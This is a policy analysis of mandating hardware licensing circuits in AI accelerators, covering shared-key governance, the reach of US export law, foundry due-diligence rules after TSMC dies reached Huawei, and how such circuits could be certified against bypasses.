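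Friendly governments have similar worries. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter. Their reasons included American control through the aircraft's software, rising costs and a wish for more independence. The comparison is limited because Europe makes its own fighters but has no substitute for Nvidia's best accelerators. In the short run, governments are therefore less able to refuse the chips, though they may resent the terms more.

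Dependence on a foreign supplier is most uncomfortable in wartime. In November 2026 Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy complained that limits on the Starshield satellite network were hampering his country's drone defences. SpaceX denied restricting the service, Newsroom America reports. A state that used AI in its defence would have to consider the possibility of a similar dispute over its operating licences.

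Supporters of an international pause reply that control could be shared. Aarne and Petrie discuss a device that two rival blocs would build and inspect together, and Buterin wants several international bodies to sign the licences. Either arrangement would stop the United States from using the system against a single country. But export enforcement depends on being able to cut off a particular buyer or stolen shipment, so a design that reassured China or France would be much less useful to the American officials who want to use licences to catch smugglers.

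### Who holds the keys

Sharing the keys would limit any one country's power, but it would leave the signatories with a veto over most of the world's AI computing. Buterin is wary of this even though he proposed such a scheme. He argues in *d/acc* that people who centralise control for safety forget that the danger often comes from the centre. One of his examples is Covid. He thinks research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, and he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws.

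Buterin also criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, for advocating that the United States race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to limit its computing power. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally.

Buterin's scheme contains several safeguards besides the shared signatures. The hardware could require proof that the signatories had published their signatures on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, which would make it difficult to supply them to a favoured owner in secret. Inspectors could check machines at random. Buterin also sees the inconvenience of going online every week as an advantage, because it would discourage governments from extending the system to consumer devices. Longer-lasting offline licences would be more convenient but would weaken that protection.

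Requiring more of a group's members to sign a licence makes forgery harder, but it also lets a smaller number of them halt computing, whether because of a real emergency or to win a concession on something else. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* bodies, a forger must steal *k* keys, but the chips stop if only *n* − *k* + 1 bodies refuse. In Buterin's three-out-of-three scheme, a forger needs all three keys and any one body can impose a pause. Under a six-out-of-nine rule, close to the two-thirds that Petrie suggests, a forger would need six keys and a pause would need four refusals.

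Buterin's all-or-nothing rule discourages this kind of blackmail, since a government that caused a refusal would also stop its own country's machines. Licences for individual chips remove that deterrent, because their issuer could threaten one company or country while leaving everyone else's chips running.

Secret exemptions would be worse still, because a pause meant to protect people from dangerous AI could give one government a large lead in building it. If a military had 1% of the world's AI computing power on chips without licensing circuits, and a pause shut down 99% of everyone else's, that military would have about half of what remained. Buterin replies that exemptions are harder to arrange in hardware than under a law that orders owners to switch off. That is plausible for chips already in data centres, but a government that controls a foundry could order unrestricted chips for itself.

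The choice is between different concentrations of power. Without a mandate, governments would have a less reliable way to stop a dangerous project, and the companies and militaries with the most chips would keep more freedom to decide for themselves. Whether people think that is safer than a mandate will depend on how likely they consider an AI catastrophe and how much they trust the signatories.

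### The disputed questions

The two sides will not settle their differences over power and trust by studying the supply chain. But a mandate also has to work, and that depends on more specific questions:

1. **How far does US law reach?** Washington would need authority over foreign factories. For a pause, it would also need authority over chips that Americans make for use at home.
2. **Can foundries catch custom designs?** A foundry would have to recognise any accelerator from its layout, whoever designed it, and check that the licensing circuits worked.
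3. **Could memory or packaging serve as a second checkpoint?** Refusing high-bandwidth memory to unlicensed designs would help only if designers could not manage without it or find another packager.
4. **How much leverage do toolmakers have over machines they have already sold?** If a foundry could keep its lithography tools running without ASML's help, a threat to withdraw service would achieve little.
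5. **Would the allies agree?** The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would bear much of the cost of a policy that Washington had designed. Pressure might win their cooperation or give them a reason to reduce their dependence on the United States.
6. **How much computing power would remain outside the system?** Nvidia dismisses the diversion uncovered so far as a drop in the ocean beside China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), while supporters of the Chip Security Act believe that smuggling is a large trade. A large Chinese supply would make smuggling matter less to export control, but it would be a serious problem for a pause.
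7. **What would it cost to train advanced AI on older chips?** A state shut out of the newest process nodes could use more chips and more electricity. The mandate would gain time only if that made training much slower or too expensive.
8. **Do location checks lead to operating licences?** Before the Chip Security Act existed, Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. As introduced in 2025, the Act would start with location checks and have officials study further mechanisms, such as slowing a chip down, which CSIS says they could require within two years. Foster now plans a separate bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Some supporters of the Act treat its wording on kill switches as a safeguard, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that lawmakers could well require kill switches later.

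## How far US export law reaches

The United States claims authority under its export law over most of the world's advanced AI chips, including many that never enter the country. BIS exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover civilian goods with possible military uses. An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it, but its owner may still be free to send it to many countries without an export licence.

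American-made goods and anything shipped from the United States are subject to the EAR. Foreign-made goods can also be subject to it under the de minimis rule, which is based on their American parts, or the foreign direct product rule, which is based on how a factory made them.

### The de minimis rule

A foreign product is subject to the EAR if American content makes up more than a set share of its value. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* gives the usual threshold as 25%, or 10% for goods going to sanctioned countries. A foreign server worth $100,000 would be covered if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but normally not if it contained $20,000. Since December 2024, any American content has generally been enough to bring certain chipmaking tools under the EAR if they will help produce advanced chips.

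An accelerator made in Taiwan may contain no American parts. The de minimis rule would then give BIS no jurisdiction over it, however much American technology the factory used.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) fills this gap. It is a family of rules, each of which applies only to products that meet both a manufacturing test and a destination test.

BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* gives two ways to meet the manufacturing test. The product may be made directly with specified technology or software, such as controlled American software for designing chips. Or it may come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential machine can bring everything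 a production line makes with it under the rule.

The destination test concerns where the product is going or who will receive it. A product that meets both tests is subject to the EAR, but that alone does not mean a particular sale needs an export licence.

BIS showed how powerful the rule could be in 2020, when it wrote a version for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A sale met this version's destination test if the seller knew that the foreign-made product would go into anything Huawei produced, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the deal. TSMC, which had been making Huawei's most advanced processors, stopped supplying them that September.

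According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS reused the Huawei approach in 2022 against Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. It also announced versions for Russia and Belarus less than a day after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine.

In October 2022 BIS added a version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips going to China and another for goods used in Chinese supercomputers. It explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that manufacturers outside the United States used American software, technology or tools to make many of the chips it wanted to control. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the chip rules and extended the licence requirement to more countries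 to make evasion harder.

The December 2024 rules applied the same idea to chipmaking machines. They cover certain foreign tools that contain a chip made with American technology, if the tools are going to China or to factories that BIS has listed. BIS also told exporters to presume that a tool contains such a chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the new rules touch virtually every piece of chipmaking equipment in the world, although some controls exempt companies from allied countries.

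In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set country-by-country limits on chip exports and widened the destination test for advanced chips to the whole world. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. But it kept the worldwide test, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. An advanced accelerator made abroad with the specified American technology or tools is now subject to the EAR wherever it is going.

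### An Israeli chip for a Brazilian buyer

Suppose an Israeli company designs an accelerator powerful enough to be on the US control list, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, and a Brazilian company buys it for its own data centre.

1. **Design in Israel.** The rule covers technology for developing or producing advanced chips as well as the chips themselves. If the designers use controlled American software, their layout may already be subject to the EAR. There is not yet a chip to control.
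2. **Manufacture in Taiwan.** US law attaches to the chip here. The foundry's production line relies on etching, deposition and inspection machines from American companies, and these are essential equipment built with American technology. Neither the designer's nationality nor the absence of American parts makes any difference.
3. **Delivery from the foundry.** Since November 2026 the foundry has needed an export licence to send such a chip anywhere abroad unless BIS's rules accept the designer. Israeli designers do not qualify for the easier "authorized" status and need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
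4. **Sale to Brazil.** The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS would judge the application case by case. The sale would escape this requirement if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller filed monthly reports.

The chip remains subject to the EAR after delivery, so the Brazilian company would also need to consider US rules before selling it to a neighbour.

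At the second step, a Dutch or Japanese machine must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, and an American component inside it would not be enough by itself. This distinction matters little in practice at a leading foundry, because it uses many American-designed machines.

If BIS had approved the designer and the buyer were in Germany, the chip would still be subject to the EAR, but its destination would not trigger a licence requirement. BIS already has jurisdiction over many sales for which it chooses not to require a licence. To impose a mandate on exports, it would have to use that jurisdiction against buyers in friendly countries, but it would not need new jurisdiction over foreign factories.

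A company may ignore US export rules even when they apply to it. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies to presume that dealing in Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chips could break its rules. Huawei continued to make Ascend chips after the warning. TSMC follows US rules because it needs American machines, software and customers. Huawei had less reason to comply because it had already lost much of what BIS could take away.

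### Making licensing circuits a condition of export

The January 2026 rule for Nvidia's H200 shows how many conditions BIS believes it can attach to a sale. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse exports of such chips to China and Macau. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case if the exporter meets several conditions:

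- An independent US laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the country, although the laboratory may test a sample from each batch.
- The total computing power of the product exported to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of what US customers have received.
- The exports must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
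- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on AI models trained on them to users that BIS does not know about.

The laboratory has to confirm the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth and other technical features. BIS could also ask it to confirm that the chip stops working when its operating licence runs out. A company that sold chips without working licensing circuits would then be unable to get an export licence.

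The legal basis for the H200 rule is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1753 of the Act authorises BIS to regulate the export and reexport of items under US jurisdiction, and their transfer within foreign countries. Section 1754 allows BIS to require licences and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. These powers do not obviously rule out a condition about a chip's design.

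A mandate would still be a bigger step than the H200 conditions, because none of them required Nvidia to change the chip, which was already on sale in the United States. But export rules have influenced chip design before, as they did with Nvidia's H20, and a rule requiring a feature would make that influence more direct.

The H200 rule also gave sellers a chance to make exports that BIS would otherwise have refused. For Germany and other countries where exports normally need no licence, BIS would have to create an export licence requirement and then waive it for chips that enforce operating licences. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly combined a worldwide licence requirement with exceptions, but nobody tested it in court because the government never enforced it.

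A mandate's purpose would also matter. The Act's stated aims include restricting exports that would add to another country's military potential and harm US security, and furthering US foreign policy. A feature that stops smuggled chips from working fits these aims well, but one meant to let governments pause AI development everywhere would fit less well unless the United States had signed a treaty for that purpose and could present the requirement as part of its foreign policy.

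BIS could act quickly because section 1762 exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before making a rule. A later administration could undo the rule just as quickly. Redesigning a chip takes years, so a designer might reasonably wait to see whether the requirement would last.

The December 2024 rules would give BIS a second point of control, because they treat a software key that unlocks hardware, or renews permission to use it, as an export-controlled item itself, classified with the software for that hardware. Operating licences closely fit this description. If an American company or agency sent them to accelerators in a restricted country, the licence files could themselves need export licences, even if the chips had arrived years before. But BIS wrote the provision with commercial products such as chip-design software in mind, and it might not cover a foreign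 or international body issuing its own operating licences.

### Controlling chips after delivery

A BIS control that took effect on 19 November 2026 went beyond the H200 rule by restricting how foreign data centres use chips they already have. BIS designed it to stop large rentals by Chinese companies, which could not legally buy the best American accelerators but could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia.

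A supplier now needs an export licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, certain companies with more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit applies to the computing power that those companies can use, whether in one building or across linked data centres.

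A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s would exceed the limit, as would five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

A pause would need a much lower limit. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. In about 15 days, 758 H100s could reach the amount of training that the treaty bans.

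Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Systems used only to recommend commercial products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them.

The control also applies if a data centre starts serving restricted customers after it has received its chips. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips neither move nor change owner. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to these customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence to continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

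Existing US export rules come closest to an operating licence when they require a chip's owner to get permission for a particular use. But the chip itself does not enforce this requirement, so if the owner ignores it, the chips in the data centre keep running until BIS finds out and persuades or punishes the owner.

### A disputed claim of authority

The new control reverses a long-standing view inside the Commerce Department. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the department considered regulating remote computing in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or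 transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Congress did not pass the bill. The law firm considers it unclear whether existing law authorises every part of the new rule. It notes that BIS's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which suggests that the government was divided over it.

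BIS also says an older rule already restricted some of these rentals. Since 2023 companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, even if the chips were going to another country. BIS now interprets this to include chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. But when BIS introduced the rule in October 2023, it said it was still considering how to regulate rented computing. This makes it harder to believe that the rule covered such rentals from the start.

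The new rule's best legal defence is that BIS is regulating the chip, which is subject to the EAR, not the rental service. If a court accepted this argument, the ruling would also help BIS defend conditions on how exported licence-enforcing chips are used. If a court decided that changing a chip's customer is not a transfer, BIS could still impose conditions before export, but it would have less power to add new ones after delivery.

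### Chips made and used in America

Export law does not cover many of the accelerators that matter most for a pause, because much of the world's frontier computing happens in the United States. The November control does not apply to American data centres, even when they serve Chinese customers. As National Law Review points out, nobody has exported the chips inside them, and the EAR defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country.

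The FDPR does not close this gap for chips made in Taiwan. The EAR defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, so sending a finished chip from Taiwan to Texas is not a reexport. A chip made in an American factory may never cross a border.

BIS could try to reach domestic chips indirectly. When Nvidia or Google sends a layout to a foundry in Taiwan, it exports technology, and BIS could make licensing circuits a condition of that export. It could also block further exports of American chipmaking tools to foundries unless they include the circuits in all the accelerators they make. Current rules already restrict tool exports based on what the receiving factory makes, but they are meant to hold back chipmaking in China and other restricted countries.

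These methods might put licensing circuits into chips bound for American data centres, but they would not require the owners to use those circuits. The manufacturer could give an American customer operating licences that last for the life of the chip. Neither method would cover an American design made in an American factory. A court might also conclude that BIS was using export powers to regulate domestic computing, which Congress had not asked it to do.

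A pause would therefore need a new statute. Congress could use its constitutional power over interstate and foreign commerce to ban the manufacture, import and sale of advanced accelerators that lack licensing circuits. One precedent is the law that lets the Federal Communications Commission set technical standards for radio equipment and keep devices that fail them off the American market. An import ban would also influence foreign foundries without relying on the FDPR, since few could afford to lose their American customers.

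The statute would also have to require owners to hold current operating licences, as Foster's planned bill would for advanced GPUs. It would need to specify who issues the licences, the grounds for refusal and how owners can appeal. Congress would have to decide who could order a general pause, how long it could last and whether the military had to obey it. An agency could not safely infer such powers from a law about exports.

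### Lawsuits and blocking laws

Companies would have difficulty challenging an export rule in an American court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the ordinary procedure for judicial review of federal regulations. A company would generally have to argue that the rule was unconstitutional or that BIS had clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

The second argument would be stronger against a mandate that reached domestic chips than against conditions on exports to China. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for the failed bill would also help a challenger. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency. But a chip company that depends on BIS for export licences might hesitate to sue it.

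A clear statute would remove most doubts about the agency's authority. Owners could still object to unfair licence refusals, or demand compensation if the law disabled chips they had bought before it passed. A law that covered only new chips and gave owners a right of appeal would be easier to defend.

Foreign governments could respond with blocking laws, which forbid companies to comply with another country's restrictions or punish them for doing so. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) identified China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as a possible response to the first chip controls. Samsung and SK hynix have factories in China, so Beijing could make it expensive for them to follow an American mandate.

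Even if a country passed a blocking law, which forbids companies to comply with certain foreign laws, its foundries would still need American machines and software. The European Union has had such a law since 1996, but many large European companies still left Iran when the United States restored sanctions in 2018, because they had more to lose in the American market. Foundries and memory makers would probably make the same choice for as long as they depended on American suppliers and customers.

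## Foundries as a checkpoint for custom chips and new designers

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators for their own data centres. Google's TPU is the best established of these custom chips, and the others are Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA. In October 2025 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced plans to install 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI was designing, starting in the second half of 2026. A mandate that listed only Nvidia's products would not cover any of these chips, or the first chip of any start-up. But these companies all rely on outside foundries, so a mandate on the foundries could cover their chips too.

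### How much computing runs on custom chips

Estimates of custom chips' share range from about a quarter to almost a half, depending on what the forecaster counts. TrendForce predicted in January 2026 that servers with custom chips would make up about 28% of AI servers shipped that year. Around the same time, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia supplied just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, leaving less than 40% for Google, Amazon, AMD and everyone else.

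Kim Dong-won's forecast of demand for high-bandwidth memory suggests that custom chips will have a larger share in 2027. It leaves 49% of demand for Google and other companies besides Nvidia and AMD. If most of that memory goes into custom designs, custom chips will account for nearly half of the total. Memory is only a rough guide to computing power. The future share matters more than the current one because licence-enforcing chips would take years to develop.

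A custom chip is also harder to regulate than an Nvidia accelerator. Nvidia sells its accelerators, and a government can attach conditions to a sale. Google mostly runs its TPUs in its own data centres and rents out time on them, so there may be no sale of the finished chip to regulate. Many custom chips are also used only in the United States, where export law barely applies to them. Amazon, for instance, built a very large Trainium cluster in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic.

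The hardest problem is firmware. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its GPUs, so a customer who wanted to remove a licence check would have to defeat Nvidia's security. Google controls the firmware for its own TPUs, so if the licence check were in firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design, Google would be enforcing the rule against itself. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by moving the check into the circuits. But Google's engineers and their partners also lay out the circuits, so an outsider would have to inspect the layout. The foundry is the obvious place to do this, because it needs the finished layout to make the chip.

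### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die (the piece of silicon inside a chip package) made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

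CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had received all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated almost 3 million. Even the lower estimate amounts to a huge failure. An Ascend 910B performs roughly a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an Nvidia H100, so 2 million dies would have the raw computing power of about 650,000 H100s, before any losses in packaging. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

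TSMC had strong reasons to obey the rules, but it still made the dies because its customer was not the company that ended up with them. Foundries also had difficulty judging what a chip could do. In the preamble to a rule issued three months after the discovery, BIS (2025) described several weaknesses in its earlier approach. Since 2023 it had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit, and BIS had given foundries no way to test customers' claims about such chips. A contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file even when analysis is allowed. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and pay another company to package it into a more powerful product.

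### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator if it is made at the 16/14 nm process node or a more advanced one, or if its transistors are non-planar, meaning that they rise above the surface of the silicon. A foundry knows which process and transistor structure it uses without asking the customer. The same presumption applies to OSATs.

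Unless someone overcomes the presumption, the foundry or OSAT has to follow the export rules for advanced accelerators. The original rule offered three ways to overcome it:

1. The chip's designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or qualifies as an "authorized" designer.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
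3. An OSAT that BIS has approved packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Under the rule, a die's transistor count is its area multiplied by the number of transistors that the process can fit into each square millimetre. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, a 300 mm² die counts as 30 billion transistors, even if the designer leaves part of it empty. The rule adds together all the dies in a package, so a designer cannot avoid it by ordering two small dies and joining them later.

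The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Broadcom, along with firms better known for other products, such as Boeing and Sony. BIS and other agencies considered each company's ownership, its export-control record and its ability to prevent misuse or diversion of computing power. OpenAI was not on the list, but it could rely on Broadcom's approval if BIS treated Broadcom as the chip's designer. If not, OpenAI could seek authorization itself, as an American company can normally become an authorized designer.

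Authorized status was meant to be temporary, covering designers until they received full approval. It is open to companies with headquarters in Taiwan or in countries on two BIS lists made up mostly of US allies, as long as they have no ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. They must also give information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS. After a cut-off date, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. A company that applied on that last day would remain authorized until late June 2027, unless BIS decided sooner.

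Every quarter, the foundry reports each authorized designer's name, address, chip models and quantity sold. It also completes a questionnaire about the customer. Warning signs include a freight company as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make advanced accelerators, and they work with far more designers and packagers.

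These reports would help track how many accelerators exist, but they omit the largest buyers. Foundries do not have to file them for approved designers, so BIS may learn how many chips a start-up has ordered but not how many Google or Amazon has ordered.

### The changes of November 2026

The 2025 rule still let a Chinese-owned designer use an advanced foundry if the finished chip was small enough and an approved company packaged it. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

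The rule that took effect on 19 November narrowed this opening. National Law Review explains that attestations about transistor counts no longer help designers located in, or ultimately owned from, China and other countries on several BIS lists, or designers from Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Such a designer now generally needs approved or authorized status. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, foundries have to check where the designer and its ultimate parent are located, because the rule is meant to catch Chinese firms that order through shell companies elsewhere.

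The restrictions also affect designers in some friendly countries. A designer headquartered in Israel cannot become authorized, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption to its business unless BIS has already approved it. BIS will consider applications for approved status from companies that have only credible plans to design a chip, but the factors it weighs include a long history of buying advanced chips, which a new company cannot have. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, began as an Israeli start-up but can presumably rely on Amazon's place on the list.

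Foundries reacted within days. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC halted some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US export licence, which would leave most Chinese designers with the much older 28 nm and 40 nm processes. TSMC also began checking owners and intermediaries more closely, and Samsung suspended some shipments.

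Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held up shipments to designers outside China. Nikkei's unnamed source said that the rule affected chips for phones and self-driving cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware overstates the change by describing the presumption about 16 nm chips as new, when it dates from January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November change more narrowly, as a reduction in the ways to overcome the presumption.

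Even on the narrower account, a US rule quickly stopped orders at foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. This is good evidence that a mandate could reach designers that have never dealt with BIS. The reported delays to phone and car chips also suggest that applying a mandate to every advanced chip could cause similar delays.

### From trusted designers to certified chips

BIS currently makes it easy for Google and Amazon to have chips made at foundries because it thinks they are unlikely to pass chips to China. That makes sense for export control, but during a pause in AI development, Google and Amazon would be among the companies that governments most needed to restrain. If the mandate exempted approved designers, it would miss much of the computing power used to develop frontier AI.

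A mandate could keep the presumption but change the evidence needed to rebut it. The foundry would treat every large, advanced logic chip as an accelerator, whoever designed it. It would refuse to make the masks until an independent certifier confirmed that the chip either contained working licensing circuits or was not an accelerator.

This would also be a better defence against intermediaries than checking customers. Sophgo could hide where its dies were going, but if the dies had contained licensing circuits, Huawei would have needed operating licences to use them, even if the foundry never discovered Huawei's involvement.

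No organisation certifies such circuits. The closest American model is the testing programme for cryptographic products under the FIPS 140 standard. Accredited private laboratories test each product, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues the certificate jointly with a Canadian agency. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, like BIS, so it could run a similar programme for accelerators. A treaty would need an international body, because China would not accept an American agency's certificates. Leaving the decision to TSMC would be unwise, since its largest customers would be the companies seeking approval.

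Certification could take place in four steps:

1. A laboratory examines a standard licensing block for each manufacturing process. Designers place the certified block in their own chips.
2. When a designer submits a finished layout, the foundry compares the block with the certified version. The laboratory checks how the block connects to the rest of the chip.
3. The foundry makes a small trial batch. The laboratory tests some of the chips and takes others apart.
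4. If the chips pass, the foundry starts full production with the same masks. The laboratory continues to test samples and repeats the earlier checks whenever the designer changes the layout.

### How a foundry could tell that the circuits work

Finding the block in the layout would be fairly easy. Foundries already insert some suppliers' protected blocks into customers' layouts, so the customer never sees the contents. The certifier could supply the licensing block in the same way, and the designer could not alter it.

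Even a genuine block may not control anything, because a designer could send data around it or add a second set of arithmetic circuits that works without it. The thousands of scattered blocks in Petrie's 2025 design would make this harder, but the certifier would still have to confirm that nothing else on the chip could do the blocks' work. To do so, it would need the designer's description of the circuits, because working out the purpose of billions of transistors from their shapes would be extremely slow. The law would have to override contracts that keep such descriptions secret. An independent laboratory could hold them more safely than a foundry that also serves the designer's competitors.

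Testing the trial chips would be simpler. The laboratory would switch on a chip without a licence and check that it could not compute. It would then load a licence for a short running time and check that the chip ran for that time and stopped. It would also check that the chip rejected forged licences, used licences and licences meant for other chips.

These tests would catch a faulty block but could easily miss a deliberate bypass. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution while it lasted. An accelerator could likewise operate within its licences until it received a secret command. This is especially dangerous with custom chips, because the company that designed the bypass would also own the chips and write the firmware that used it.

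Taking chips apart offers some protection. The laboratory would remove the layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the circuits with the approved layout. Because all the chips in a production run come from the same masks, a few samples can provide a lot of information about a run of a million. They are less useful for detecting changes made afterwards. Many chips contain electrical fuses that the manufacturer sets after production, and a fuse could turn off a licensing block that had passed every test. The certifier would have to check that no fuse or testing mode could do this.

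Certification could also be too slow. Under FIPS 140 it can take more than a year, and an accelerator may be out of date within a few years. Using a standard block would save some of the work, but the laboratory would still have to check the block's connections in every new design.

### Splitting an accelerator into smaller chips

Any threshold gives designers a reason to stay just below it. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia made versions of its accelerators for China with slower links between chips, which put them outside the rules. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one based on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its die area. The strictest controls now cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

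The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4. A chip with a fifth of its circuits would have a TPP of about 3,170 and the same density, well above the limit. But it would have only around 16 billion transistors, so it would probably pass the transistor test, even with high-bandwidth memory. The chip would still legally be a controlled accelerator, but an attestation about its size would not reveal that the designer had misdescribed its performance.

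A designer could avoid the limit without deception by dividing the H100's work among ten separately packaged chips, each with a TPP of 1,583. This would waste time and energy, because data moves more slowly between packages than within one. The waste would usually give an ordinary customer good reason to buy a larger chip. But a company trying to keep working through a pause might accept it, and Google already has long experience linking thousands of TPUs into one system.

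A lower threshold would close this gap but would also cover more phones, cars and personal computers. Buterin wanted to exclude consumer devices, and a certifier would struggle to examine so many designs. A better test might combine a low performance threshold with the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange data quickly, which phone processors have little need to do. Nvidia's slower-link versions show that designers would exploit this test too, but the link-speed limit could be set low enough to make a large cluster of unlicensed chips impractical.

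### Samsung, Intel and in-house factories

A designer that disliked TSMC's checks could look for another foundry. Samsung has a much smaller share of the market but makes advanced chips, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract that Tesla said would include making its next AI chip in Texas. Intel has opened its newest factories to outside customers, and Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use Intel's 18A process for a chip. Both manufacturers depend on American technology, and BIS has approved both as packagers. A designer would therefore gain little by moving an order to either, as long as the mandate covered all three companies equally.

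If enforcement were uneven, the designer would have a reason to move. 이 reports concern in South Korea that the November rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies by restricting a fast route for orders from designers in third countries. A foundry that needs customers more than TSMC does might be tempted to accept weak evidence about a chip, which is another reason to have the same outside certifier examine every design.

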